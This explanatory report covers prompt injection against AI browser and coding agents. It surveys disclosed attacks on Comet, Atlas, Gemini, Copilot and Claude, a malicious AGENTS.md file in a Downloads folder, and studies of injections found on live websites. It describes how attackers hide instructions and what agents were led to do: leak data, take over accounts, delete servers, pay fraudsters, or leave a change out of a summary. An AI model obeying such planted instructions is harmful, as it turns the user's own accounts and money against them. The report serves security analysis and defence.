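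Asking an agent for a summary can still expose private data. If the user asks for a summary of an attacker's email, the prompt may contain both the attacker's instruction and private text from earlier in the conversation. Willison counts a clickable link as a way to send data out, because the model can put the private text in the link's address.

If the product remembers earlier chats, false information from a page can also affect later ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake bank website with a false telephone number. A user who later asks the assistant for the bank's number might get the false one, even though the page contained no injected instruction.

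### Is the flaw inherent?

People who call prompt injection inherent may mean that the input format cannot guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in a web page, or that training cannot make such failures rare. The structure of current models supports the first claim well but does not establish the second.

Pant and colleagues offer a formal version of the first. Imagine trying to tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

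error = ½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how different the two groups of representations are. D is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At D = 0.9, for example, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap.

For single tokens, some overlap is certain because the same words appear in both groups. Pant and colleagues assume that the groups also overlap deeper inside the model, although representations there also reflect the surrounding text and could in principle be completely separate. They support this assumption with measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which instructions and user messages were most distinct in the early-middle layers and became less distinct towards the output.

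They also argue that training cannot guarantee that a model will respond well to every instruction an attacker writes. A developer can train a model on only a limited number of examples, whereas an attacker can reword an instruction in practically unlimited ways.

This is a convincing argument against a guarantee, but the proof also concludes that the model must fail on some rewording. That does not follow, because a model may handle an untested case correctly. The property claimed to be impossible also differs slightly from resistance to prompt injection. It requires a model's decisions, such as whether to use a tool, to stay the same when somebody rewords untrusted text without changing its meaning. A model that obeyed every injected instruction, however worded, could meet that requirement and would be useless as a defence.

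A model can lack guaranteed protection against attacks without failing often. In their own experiment, the researchers tried five types of attack on two small models, and both refused every harmful request.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar result for defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it cannot make every output safe. This again rules out a perfect defence under certain conditions, but does not estimate how often an attacker will succeed.

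Neither result covers every possible system. Pant and colleagues exclude designs that keep trusted and untrusted text structurally apart, and systems in which a separate program decides which actions to allow. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built models that give instructions and data different embeddings, which made the models more resistant in tests. The missing boundary between instructions and data is a feature of current designs and may not be permanent.

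Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page and asked agents to summarise the page. All but one of the models followed the command in at most 2% of attempts, so training had worked well against this familiar attack. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. They suspect that the models had learned to recognise common attacks without learning to tell where text came from. Newer models may do better, which their measured attack success rates would show.

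Even a low failure rate would be weaker protection than parameterised queries, which spare developers from having to anticipate the attacker's wording or worry about how many times he tries. With a language model, both matter, and the acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent can reach. A misleading summary once in a thousand pages may be tolerable, but the same rate is harder to accept for an agent that can read a user's email and send money. David C advises developers who cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether they should use a language model for the task at all.

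## Why does the problem keep appearing in new browsers and tools?

An agent has no boundary between instructions and data, so a page can steer it. This only partly explains why researchers keep finding the weakness in products from different companies, sometimes on launch day and sometimes just after a patch.

### The disclosures since August 2025

Most of the researchers who found these attacks work for companies with a stake in the subject. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival to Comet, and followed their first report with *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* two months later. LayerX sells browser security and published *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* about an attack it named CometJacking. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) comes from Cato Networks, which sells network security, and Zenity (2026) sells security for AI agents.

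Individual users and researchers were the first to demonstrate attacks on Atlas. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) described some of these demonstrations. Aviatrix, another security vendor, summarised a talk that Chaikin gave at Black Hat, a large security conference, in August 2026.

| Published | Finder | Product | Entry point | Result | Vendor response |
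|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | Comet | A comment on a Reddit post | Takeover of the user's Perplexity account | Perplexity issued fixes, which Brave found incomplete |
| October 2025 | LayerX (CometJacking) | Comet | A link with instructions in its address | Theft of emails and calendar data | Perplexity saw "no security impact" |
| October 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | Comet, Fellou | Faint text in a screenshot (Comet); visible text on a page (Fellou) | The agent followed the attacker's instructions | Brave listed no fix from either company |
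| October 2025 | Individuals, in the days after launch | Atlas | A Google document; a button on a web page | A false reply; a malicious link on the clipboard | OpenAI called prompt injection unsolved and described its safeguards |
| November 2025 | Simonovich (HashJack) | Comet, Copilot in Edge, Gemini in Chrome | The end of a link to a legitimate site | Misleading answers in all three; data theft in Comet only | Microsoft and Perplexity fixed it; Google declined |
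| March 2026 | Zenity (PleaseFix) | Comet | A calendar invitation | Theft of local files; takeover of a password manager account | Perplexity fixed it before publication |
| June 2026 | LayerX | Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma, Claude's Chrome extension | A web page | All six leaked test credentials | OpenAI fixed it; Anthropic's patch failed, according to LayerX; Perplexity closed the report; the others did not reply |
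| August 2026 | Zenity (PleaseFix, continued) | Claude and Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas, Copilot in Edge | Emails, links, calendar invitations and browsing history | Account takeovers and, in some cases, control of the computer | Some vendors issued fixes; others called the behaviour intended |
| August 2026 | Chaikin, according to Aviatrix | Opera's AI browser, Comet, Atlas | Hidden instructions in web content | Possible data theft and account takeover | Aviatrix gives none |

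### The products share a design

A web address can end in a # sign and a short label, which normally tells the browser where on the page to start. Simonovich put instructions there, in links to legitimate sites, and tested them in the summer of 2025 on Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome. All three products, each from a different company, passed the complete address to their models and gave answers shaped by the instructions. The sites' owners could not have noticed the instructions, because browsers do not send that part of the address to the server.

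Each company had made the same understandable choice to tell the assistant exactly where the user was, so this could happen without any shared faulty code.

Chaikin and Sahib found the same pattern in Comet and Fellou, neither of which kept the user's request separate from web content. Fellou resisted some hidden text but treated all visible page content as trusted. It also sent a site's content to the model whenever the user asked it to go there, even if they didn't ask for a summary.

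The same payload can also work on different models. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* describes a test by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, in which a user asked a coding agent to check an open-source library for security problems. Injected instructions in the library's documentation led Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run a malicious program when they were in modes that let them approve their own commands. The payload worked unchanged on three Anthropic models and one from OpenAI.

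Some attacks transfer less easily. HashJack failed when Simonovich tried the same prompts on Atlas and on Claude's Chrome extension. A new product that shares the common design will probably have some weakness of this kind, but an attacker can't infer from the design which payload will work.

### Each new kind of content is another way in

Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in faint blue on a yellow background, which a person would probably overlook. Comet extracted the words from the screenshot and gave them to the model with the user's question. A filter that inspected only the page's text would have missed them. Goodside had used much the same trick on GPT-4 in 2023, but that model could only give a silly answer, whereas Comet's model could operate a browser.

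Atlas had a similar problem in its address bar, which accepted both web addresses and commands to the agent. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025) reports a finding by the security company NeuralTrust, published three days after the launch. Text that looked like a web address could contain instructions, and Atlas treated them as the user's own command. This gave the attacker more authority than a web page should have, because the address bar is one of the few places where the agent has good reason to assume that the input comes from the user.

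Zenity's attacks used calendar invitations, which a stranger can send, and the browser's history. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a single click by the user or the agent was enough to plant false entries in the history, which the agent later read as facts about the user. The entries remained until the user cleared the history. In Zenity's demonstrations, Gemini deleted live servers in a cloud account because of such entries, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository. A developer might reasonably have regarded the history as the user's own data and not checked it as untrusted content.

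Some early demonstrations were less serious. Futurism's *Agent Grift* reported that on the day Atlas launched, a security researcher hid instructions in pale grey text in a Google document, and ChatGPT replied "Trust No AI" instead of summarizing it. This confirmed that text in a document could steer the model, but nobody lost any data. In the clipboard demonstration that Nolan described, the agent clicked a button on a web page that copied a malicious link, and the user might later paste the link and land on a fake login page. This is as much a trick with web code as a prompt injection, because the agent only had to click an ordinary-looking button.

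### A patch closes one route

Perplexity introduced a fix on 27 July 2025, two days after Brave's Chaikin and Sahib first reported the flaw. They tested Comet again the next day and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and they published their findings a week later. Further tests showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, so they reported it again.

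Perplexity responded to the calendar attack with a different kind of fix. It blocked the agent's access to files on the user's computer with a software rule, which does not depend on the model's judgement, but Zenity got past the rule twice.

These two failures have slightly different causes. A rule that blocks file access is ordinary software, so it should hold once programmers have found and closed every way around it. But it protects only the files. The agent can still follow the instructions in the invitation, so an attacker can ask for something else. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, sees no way to block prompt injection attacks "as a class".

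Patches are still useful because finding a new route takes an attacker time and skill, and a vendor can sometimes close several related routes at once. Microsoft told Simonovich that it had fixed HashJack in Edge and had also looked for variants.

Some flaws stay open because vendors do not regard them as flaws. CyberInsider reports that Perplexity marked both of LayerX's reports on CometJacking "not applicable". LayerX published its findings in early October 2025 and told The Hacker News (*CometJacking*, 2025) that one malicious link could turn Perplexity's browser into an "insider threat".

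HashJack got a similar response at first. Bugcrowd, which handled vulnerability reports for Perplexity, closed the case on 19 August 2025 because it saw no security impact. Bugcrowd reopened the case after Simonovich supplied more examples, and in October the report received the highest severity rating. Perplexity completed its fix on 18 November, almost 16 weeks after Simonovich first reported the problem.

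Google reproduced HashJack within two days but classified the behaviour as intended and decided not to fix it. The decision depended on what Gemini in Chrome could do in 2025, which made it easier to defend than it sounds. Gemini could show the user a false answer or a misleading link, but it could not act on HashJack's instructions, and Chrome often turned the links into Google searches.

### New powers make an old flaw worth more

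Simonovich's HashJack tests allow an unusually direct comparison because they covered the same weakness in products with different capabilities. In one scenario, a user on a bank's website asks about a loan. Comet's assistant could request web pages by itself, so the injected instruction made it send the user's account number, transaction history and contact details in a request to the attacker's server. Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome did not make such requests in the tests. Edge also asked the user to confirm before it opened a link.

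Vendors have since added powers to several of these products. Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, the abstract of a conference talk by Zenity's co-founder, lists what each browser allowed:

- Comet could open files on the user's computer.
- Gemini and Edge could reach localhost, the address for programs running on the user's own machine.
- Claude could run scripts on any website.

Bargury considers these design choices, not vulnerabilities in themselves. But they let an attacker who steers the agent do things that browser makers spent decades preventing web pages from doing.

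Claude's ability to run scripts can increase the damage from prompt injection. Zenity sent a malicious email to a test account and had the user ask Claude to summarize the inbox. According to Zenity, the attack then stole the user's Gmail data, shared their entire Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts, even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

Access to localhost matters most to developers, who often run databases and programming tools there without a password because outsiders normally cannot connect. Zenity used such tools to gain control of a test machine with Comet and with Gemini, and it corrupted a database with Edge. Users who don't run such programs would not be exposed to these particular attacks.

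A limit on one agent may also fail if that agent can ask another for help. In another demonstration, Atlas put goods in the victim's Amazon basket and entered the attacker's address, but could not complete the purchase. It then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order.

### One page can reach many agents

An attacker can post a comment or page once, and any number of agents may read it. Brave's attack used a single Reddit comment, and Zenity placed a link under a popular social media post. With HashJack, the attacker does not need to publish anything on the target site, because anyone can write a link to it.

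If 20,000 browser agents read a comment containing a payload that works one time in a thousand, about 20 users would be affected, and the attacker would have done no more work than to attack one. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account, which would pass the attack on to people who trust the sender.

The real number would usually be smaller, because the agents would have to be logged in to something valuable and a payload that works on Comet may do nothing in Claude. A comment that thousands of agents read is also easier to discover. Nolan reported that OpenAI's security chief told users at the Atlas launch that the company was building systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Such systems are most likely to catch attacks that are widespread and take little effort.

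These attacks are also easy for researchers to demonstrate, which is one reason there are so many disclosures. Willison remarked on this ease in October 2025, and it made him doubt browser agents as a category.

### The file in the Downloads folder

The same problem has spread to coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, published an investigation on 22 October 2026. The investigation began with a customer's machine, where a coding agent had tried to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the installation.

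Forever traced the instruction to a text file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to tell coding agents how to work on a project. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that this one looked like dull engineering guidelines and targeted OpenAI's Codex.

Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's machine. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever's researchers assume a browser saved it from a website. A page can place a file in the Downloads folder without a click if the browser's settings allow it. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* notes that the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed this with a harmless file, but that test does not establish what happened on the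 customer's machine.

Forever then reproduced the attack on Codex and built a different one for Claude Code.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The file from the customer's machine | A new file that Forever wrote |
| What the agent did | Changed its own settings and installed a package | Redirected its traffic, including the user's login token, to Forever's server |
| Success in Forever's tests | More than 90% of attempts | About 50% of attempts |
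| Evidence of a real attack | Yes, blocked before installation | None |

Most of the Codex tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator. Forever ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine. The change to Codex's settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would also run the attacker's command.

The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool. It normally asks a person to approve a change like the one in the test, and it often refused changes that looked suspicious. The two success rates are a poor measure of which product is safer, because the tests used different files and the attackers had different goals. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* adds that an attack's success depends on how the user has configured the agent.

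The attack requires somebody to start an agent in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers do this at least sometimes, and Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that started there. About a quarter of all agent sessions also open a browser, so an agent could visit the page that drops the file and later follow the file's instructions.

This attack differs from those on AI browsers because a coding agent is supposed to follow AGENTS.md, whereas a browser agent should treat a web page as information. Even a model that ranked every source exactly as its developer intended would obey a planted copy, since the file's name does not show who wrote it. Forever's researchers therefore believe that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, although a product could still ask the user before trusting an instruction file that has just arrived from the web.

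NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* had already described a related weakness in Codex, in which a malicious software library writes its own AGENTS.md file. The file makes Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk, since an attacker who controls a library can already run code. That is a fair answer to NVIDIA's case, but it would not apply to a file from a website, where the attacker has no code running on the machine until the agent installs it.

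### The finders choose what to publish

A sceptic could point out that nearly all of these disclosures double as advertising. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity announced a $125 million funding round in the same week as its Black Hat talk. Akamai, a large internet company, has acquired LayerX. Forever publicised a file that its own product had blocked. Tom's Hardware observed that Brave and Guardio, a security firm that also examined Comet, both gained more by disclosing the flaws than they would have by exploiting them.

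This probably affects which results become public and how the finders describe them. A company has little reason to publish a week of failed attacks, and a demonstration that steals the contents of a password manager attracts more attention than one that corrupts a summary. The term "zero-click" can also mislead, since the user in Zenity's calendar attack still had to ask the agent to accept the invitation.

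The researchers are less likely to have invented the flaws. Google reproduced HashJack, Microsoft confirmed it, and Perplexity patched several of the others. Simonovich reported that his attack failed on two products, which weakened his own headline. People with no security product to sell also support the findings, including the AI Now Institute and the University of Washington researchers who used Atlas to steal data across websites. Vendors have a bias too, since closing a report as "not applicable" spares them the cost of a fix and the embarrassment.

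The evidence is weaker for Chaikin's talk. Aviatrix described it as an "incident" in which attackers had exploited the browsers, but its summary begins with a researcher presenting findings at a conference. The summary then recommends the kind of controls that Aviatrix sells. The talk supports the claim that the three browsers were still vulnerable in 2026, but the summary isn't evidence that criminals had attacked them.

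### What the number of disclosures can show

The disclosures in the table covered nine browser products between August 2025 and August 2026. They are good evidence that the weakness is widespread and that new products tend to have it, but much weaker evidence of how common attacks are, or even of how quickly the number of flaws is growing.

The dates partly reflect when it suited researchers to publish. LayerX published its test in June 2026 but had sent its findings to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so the result mostly describes older versions of the products. Two of the nine entries fall in August 2026 because Black Hat took place then. Comet appears in eight of the nine, which may mean it was less secure than its competitors, but it was also one of the first browser agents on the market, so researchers had more time to test it.

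There is no agreed way to count these flaws, either. Zenity used the name PleaseFix for one browser in March and for five in August, so a reader could count one flaw, five or more. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, credits both LayerX and the University of Washington with LayerX's test, perhaps because it merged two separate studies. Vendors' decisions are also inconsistent. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined a report that Forever filed on 23 July 2026 about another flaw but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day.

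Most importantly, the disclosures don't report how many attacks the researchers tried before they found one that worked, so readers can't use them to estimate how often an agent fails. Only the file in the Downloads folder came from a user's machine, and Forever stopped that attack before the agent could install anything.

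## Are attackers already using it on the public web?

Some attackers already use prompt injection on the public web, but mostly with crude methods and on a small scale. Researchers have found thousands of live pages with instructions addressed to AI systems. Most are meant to spoil a bot's output or keep bots away from a site, and only a few would cause a user to lose money or data if they worked. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have documented a confirmed loss to an AI browser user.

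### Searching an archive of the web

The best counts of prompt injections on live websites come from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of two to three billion web pages a month. Unlike growth in bug reports, these counts can be expressed as a share of all the pages searched, and researchers can repeat the same search on a later copy.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a three-step search. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

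Most of the injections Google found were harmless or merely self-serving, such as pranks, notes asking AI summaries to add context, and attempts to get a business recommended or keep AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading. The malicious injections tried to steal data or destroy files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes some that told the AI to collect login details and send them to an email address. Google thought its example of data theft was a site author's experiment and its example of file deletion was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

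In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) estimated how common injections are, which Google did not do. They processed about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). They compiled 3,963 phrases by varying the wording of known attacks and searched every page for them. After reviewing the matches, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

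The prevalence is therefore

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would meet one roughly every three and a half years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, of course. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, but some job and shopping sites had high rates even near the top. An attacker can also push a page up the search results for the very thing an agent is looking for.

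The study's headline total is larger, at 15,387 injections, because the researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. Because they retrieved only responses that matched their phrases, the extra cases are useful as examples but can't be used to estimate prevalence.

### Most of the instructions come from site owners

Most of this text comes from site operators rather than attackers. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 81% of the Common Crawl injections to site operators and found another 18% in material that people publish through a platform, such as job adverts. Only 220 injections, fewer than 2%, were in comments, forum posts and similar contributions from visitors. This last group most closely matches the Reddit attack on Comet. Its true share is probably higher, because the archive leaves out most social media.

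The researchers also sorted all 15,387 injections by aim. The numbers for the main aims, listed below, add up to more than the total because one injection can have several aims.

| What the text tries to make the AI do | Injections | Hosts | Who would suffer if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce nonsense, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 | Whoever runs the bot, or a user who wanted a summary |
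| Leave personal or copyrighted material alone | 4,093 | 1,795 | Whoever runs the bot |
| Reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 | Somebody who is using AI secretly |
| Drop its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Unclear |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | A user who trusts the answer |
| Run or repeat a destructive command | 157 | 24 | The owner of the computer or database |
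| Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 | The user or the developer |

The last two rows contain at most 170 injections, about 1% of the total, on at most 151 pages. Even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl, they would be only about one page in eight million. The study has no separate category for unauthorised payments, so some may be counted under another heading.

Khodayari and colleagues class the nonsense payloads as offensive, but they also describe a conflict between site owners and the bots that collect their content. An owner who makes a scraper return random numbers may see this as self-defence. The same text could still spoil a summary for someone using an AI browser, since the browser's assistant can read it just as a scraper can.

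Tests that make an AI reveal itself have a similar side effect. An employer may hide a request for an odd word in an application form to catch applicants who have AI write their answers. If a browser agent fills in the form and includes the word, its user may be rejected, which is a real harm but not theft.

Hidden prompts that promote a business are harder to classify. One that asks an AI to call a spa the best in town is ordinary marketing delivered in an unusual way, and the harm to the user is a worse recommendation. The same method is much more dangerous when a fake bank or investment site uses it.

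### How fast is it growing?

Google repeated its search on several monthly copies of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If this rate held, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0).

So few data points can't establish a trend. Google published the percentage without the counts, so the increase could have been from 50 cases to 66, which one person with several pages might produce. The pages in the archive also change from month to month. Google still forecasts that attacks will grow in both scale and sophistication, because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to cut their own costs. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that attacks are already increasing.

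Khodayari and colleagues provide a rough check on growth before Google's period. They found Internet Archive copies from about a year earlier for 8,620 of their 9,676 pages, and 5,672 of those copies already contained an injection. The true number a year earlier was probably higher, since some pages had no old copy and others may have removed their injections before October 2025. The total number of injections therefore probably grew over the year by less than the roughly 1.7-fold increase from 5,672 to 9,676.

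This suggests that much of the text addressed to AI systems has been on the web for some time and is not part of a sudden increase. Google's findings don't conflict with this, because Google measured a later period and counted only malicious cases.

### The criminal cases

Security companies have reported several attempts that look like ordinary crime adapted for AI. A March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the clearest one, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page instructed any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden and worded in different ways so that some might get through even if a filter caught the rest.

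The intended victim here was a shopper, who could be cheated without using an AI browser. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

The report lists 12 other cases, some of them aimed more directly at agents. One page contained instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, and another contained instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. A blog post on web accessibility included a prompt to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Of the injections Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. Unit 42 gave no total, so these shares can't be converted into numbers of attacks.

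A month later, Forcepoint, another security company, published ten payloads from live sites. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani treats all ten as attacks and writes that each ends with the agent carrying out a real-world action. However, he documents only the text on the pages, not an agent obeying it or a victim.

Some of the ten look much less threatening than his descriptions suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* called several "fairly innocuous". One is an instruction for AI systems to credit the site's author and mention cows. Another, in a comment labelled "AI funnies", is meant to make the model refuse to answer. Sewani thinks the label may be there to mislead anyone who inspects the code, but it may be accurate. A third contains a demand for a secret key and mentions a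 "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so it may belong to a game.

The PayPal request was also among Forcepoint's ten, on one of the same sites that Unit 42 had listed. Sewani regards the exact amount and step-by-step instructions as proof that the payload is ready for use in an attack. Those details would also fit a joke, since the payload gives an agent little reason why its user would want to send a stranger $5,000. An agent with a saved payment method might still obey it, so whether it was meant as a joke matters less to the user than to someone counting criminals.

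Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* provides better evidence of an organised effort. In July 2026 the company described two campaigns, the first of which works like this:

1. The attacker publishes fake documentation for a programming library and fills the page with keywords, so that it ranks high in searches about the library.
2. An agent that is helping with a programming task finds the page.
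3. Hidden text, and a block of data meant for search engines, present a $3 licence as the normal way to fix an error.
4. If the agent pays by card or cryptocurrency, the attacker receives the money. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake licence key.

The low price and plausible reason make this more convincing than a bare demand for $5,000. Zscaler traced ten repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to the same attacker, with each linked to a similar website. One of those sites was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had reported in March, so the operation seems to have lasted for months, and adding the companies' lists together would count some sites twice.

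The second campaign used a copy of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. A user who asked an assistant for the DeBank login page might then have received the fake site's address.

Sewani thinks similar wording on different sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they studied, but they saw no evidence of coordination. The most common injection phrase has been famous since 2022, so many people could have copied it independently. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Zscaler's ten repositories, published three months later, are the best counterexample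 so far, though one persistent attacker could have made them all.

### What a search for phrases gets wrong

Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all began by searching for known phrases. Such a search finds a lot of text that is not an attack because, as Sewani points out, defenders use the same phrases to explain attacks. Google found that most of its matches were harmless. In the Common Crawl part of their study, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of their 27,860 matches, and many of the rest were in tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

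Unit 42's article shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. It begins by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and ignore the commands quoted on it. A search for text addressed to AI agents could reasonably flag that instruction, even though it is meant to protect the reader.

The opposite error is more worrying, because a phrase search misses text that an attacker has disguised. The advertisement page alone used many of the available methods:

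- invisible characters between the letters of a word
- letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones
- a sentence split among several parts of the page
- encoded text, and instructions in several languages
- a script that assembles the instruction only after the page has loaded

A model may be able to read all of these, but a search for exact English phrases in the original page code would miss them, as well as any words in an image. Some payloads need no disguise because they use none of the usual phrases. The text about a $3 licence could work by describing a programming error and a way to fix it.

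These gaps limit what the studies can show about the type and sophistication of injections, as well as their number. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found were direct attempts to override the model's task, but most of their search phrases came from attacks of that kind. Google's finding of low sophistication has the same weakness, since searching for well-known phrases will mostly catch people who use them. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

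An attacker's server can evade the search by showing one page to an archive and another to an AI agent. Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated this in October 2026 using HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. According to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it, the server recognised an AI agent by how the agent identified itself, then added a header inviting it to download and run a script. A person who opened the same address in an ordinary browser would have seen nothing unusual.

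The company also searched 217 million responses from a newer Common Crawl archive. It found 7,959 sites that sent headers intended for AI agents, but only 30 of these, about 0.4%, were attempting an injection (Andrews, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, 2026). Most of the others pointed to a guide for AI systems or to a service that agents can use, according to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026). Signals Corps then checked llms.txt files, in which sites describe themselves to AI systems, and found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites.

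Even some of the 30 did not appear criminal. One header contained a request for the answer "meow". A more alarming one contained an instruction for agents to run a program, but the program was a legitimate security scanner, and the header belonged to AgentPwn, a research project that sets traps for AI agents to see what they do.

Some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found could never reach the model in a typical AI browser. More than half were in response headers, and about 70% were in headers, code comments and other parts of a page that a browser never displays. A tool that fetches the raw response may pass all of this to the model, but a browser agent that works from the displayed page would not normally receive the headers.

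None of these searches covers private messages either. Researchers have attacked browser agents through emails and calendar invitations, which an archive of public pages doesn't contain. Google has said it will study social media separately.

### Do the payloads on live sites work?

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey the injections the team had found. They chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize each affected page. They gave each model the page in four forms and ran each combination once, for a total of 5,200 trials. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

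| Form in which the model received the page | Instruction followed | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The complete response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest form, and small models followed 8% of the instructions they received that way. According to the researchers, this is because removing the code also removes the signs that somebody had hidden the text, so the instruction looks like an ordinary part of the page. The low figures for the two longest forms are partly misleading because some models could not process so much text and failed before they could follow any instructions.

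Large commercial models did better. In 800 trials, the closed-source group, which included OpenAI's GPT models, followed the instruction 5 times and pointed out the injection about a quarter of the time. In six trials across all the models, the model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The trials used existing payloads, most of them crude. The models had no browser to control, so the worst outcome was a bad summary. The results support the view that most injections now on the web would fail against a good model, but they don't measure what a determined attacker could do to an agent.

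Zscaler's test came closer to a real agent. The company built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it pretend money with no spending limit, and sent it to the fake documentation. The agent made the payment with 4 of the 26 models, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the greatest possible damage. A commercial product might have asked the user before paying.

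The fake DeBank site had less success. GPT-5.4 accepted it as genuine when given other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given no other source. The fake fooled no model that could compare it with the official site. Mascellino (2026) observes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the results depended heavily on the model and on how much context it had. An assistant that searches for the official site before recommending a login page would have a good chance of avoiding this trap.

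### Has anybody lost money or data?

*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support this. Zscaler named no victim, and its own agent paid with pretend money.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the fake licence, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Even a payment that matched the price would not have shown that an AI agent made it, because the page offered the same licence to human developers.

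The malicious file in a Downloads folder was on a real customer's machine, but it targeted a coding agent, and security software blocked the attack.

Some attacks may have succeeded even though no victim has been confirmed. A browser agent acts through the user's own browser and accounts, so a bank or email provider may see nothing unusual. The user may never learn which page contained the instruction, and would probably report a stolen password or a fraudulent payment, not a prompt injection. However, the first confirmed victim would bring a lot of publicity to the companies that search for these attacks, so they would probably have noticed a large series of thefts by now. A few scattered thefts could easily have passed for ordinary fraud.

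## How often do attacks succeed against current browser agents?

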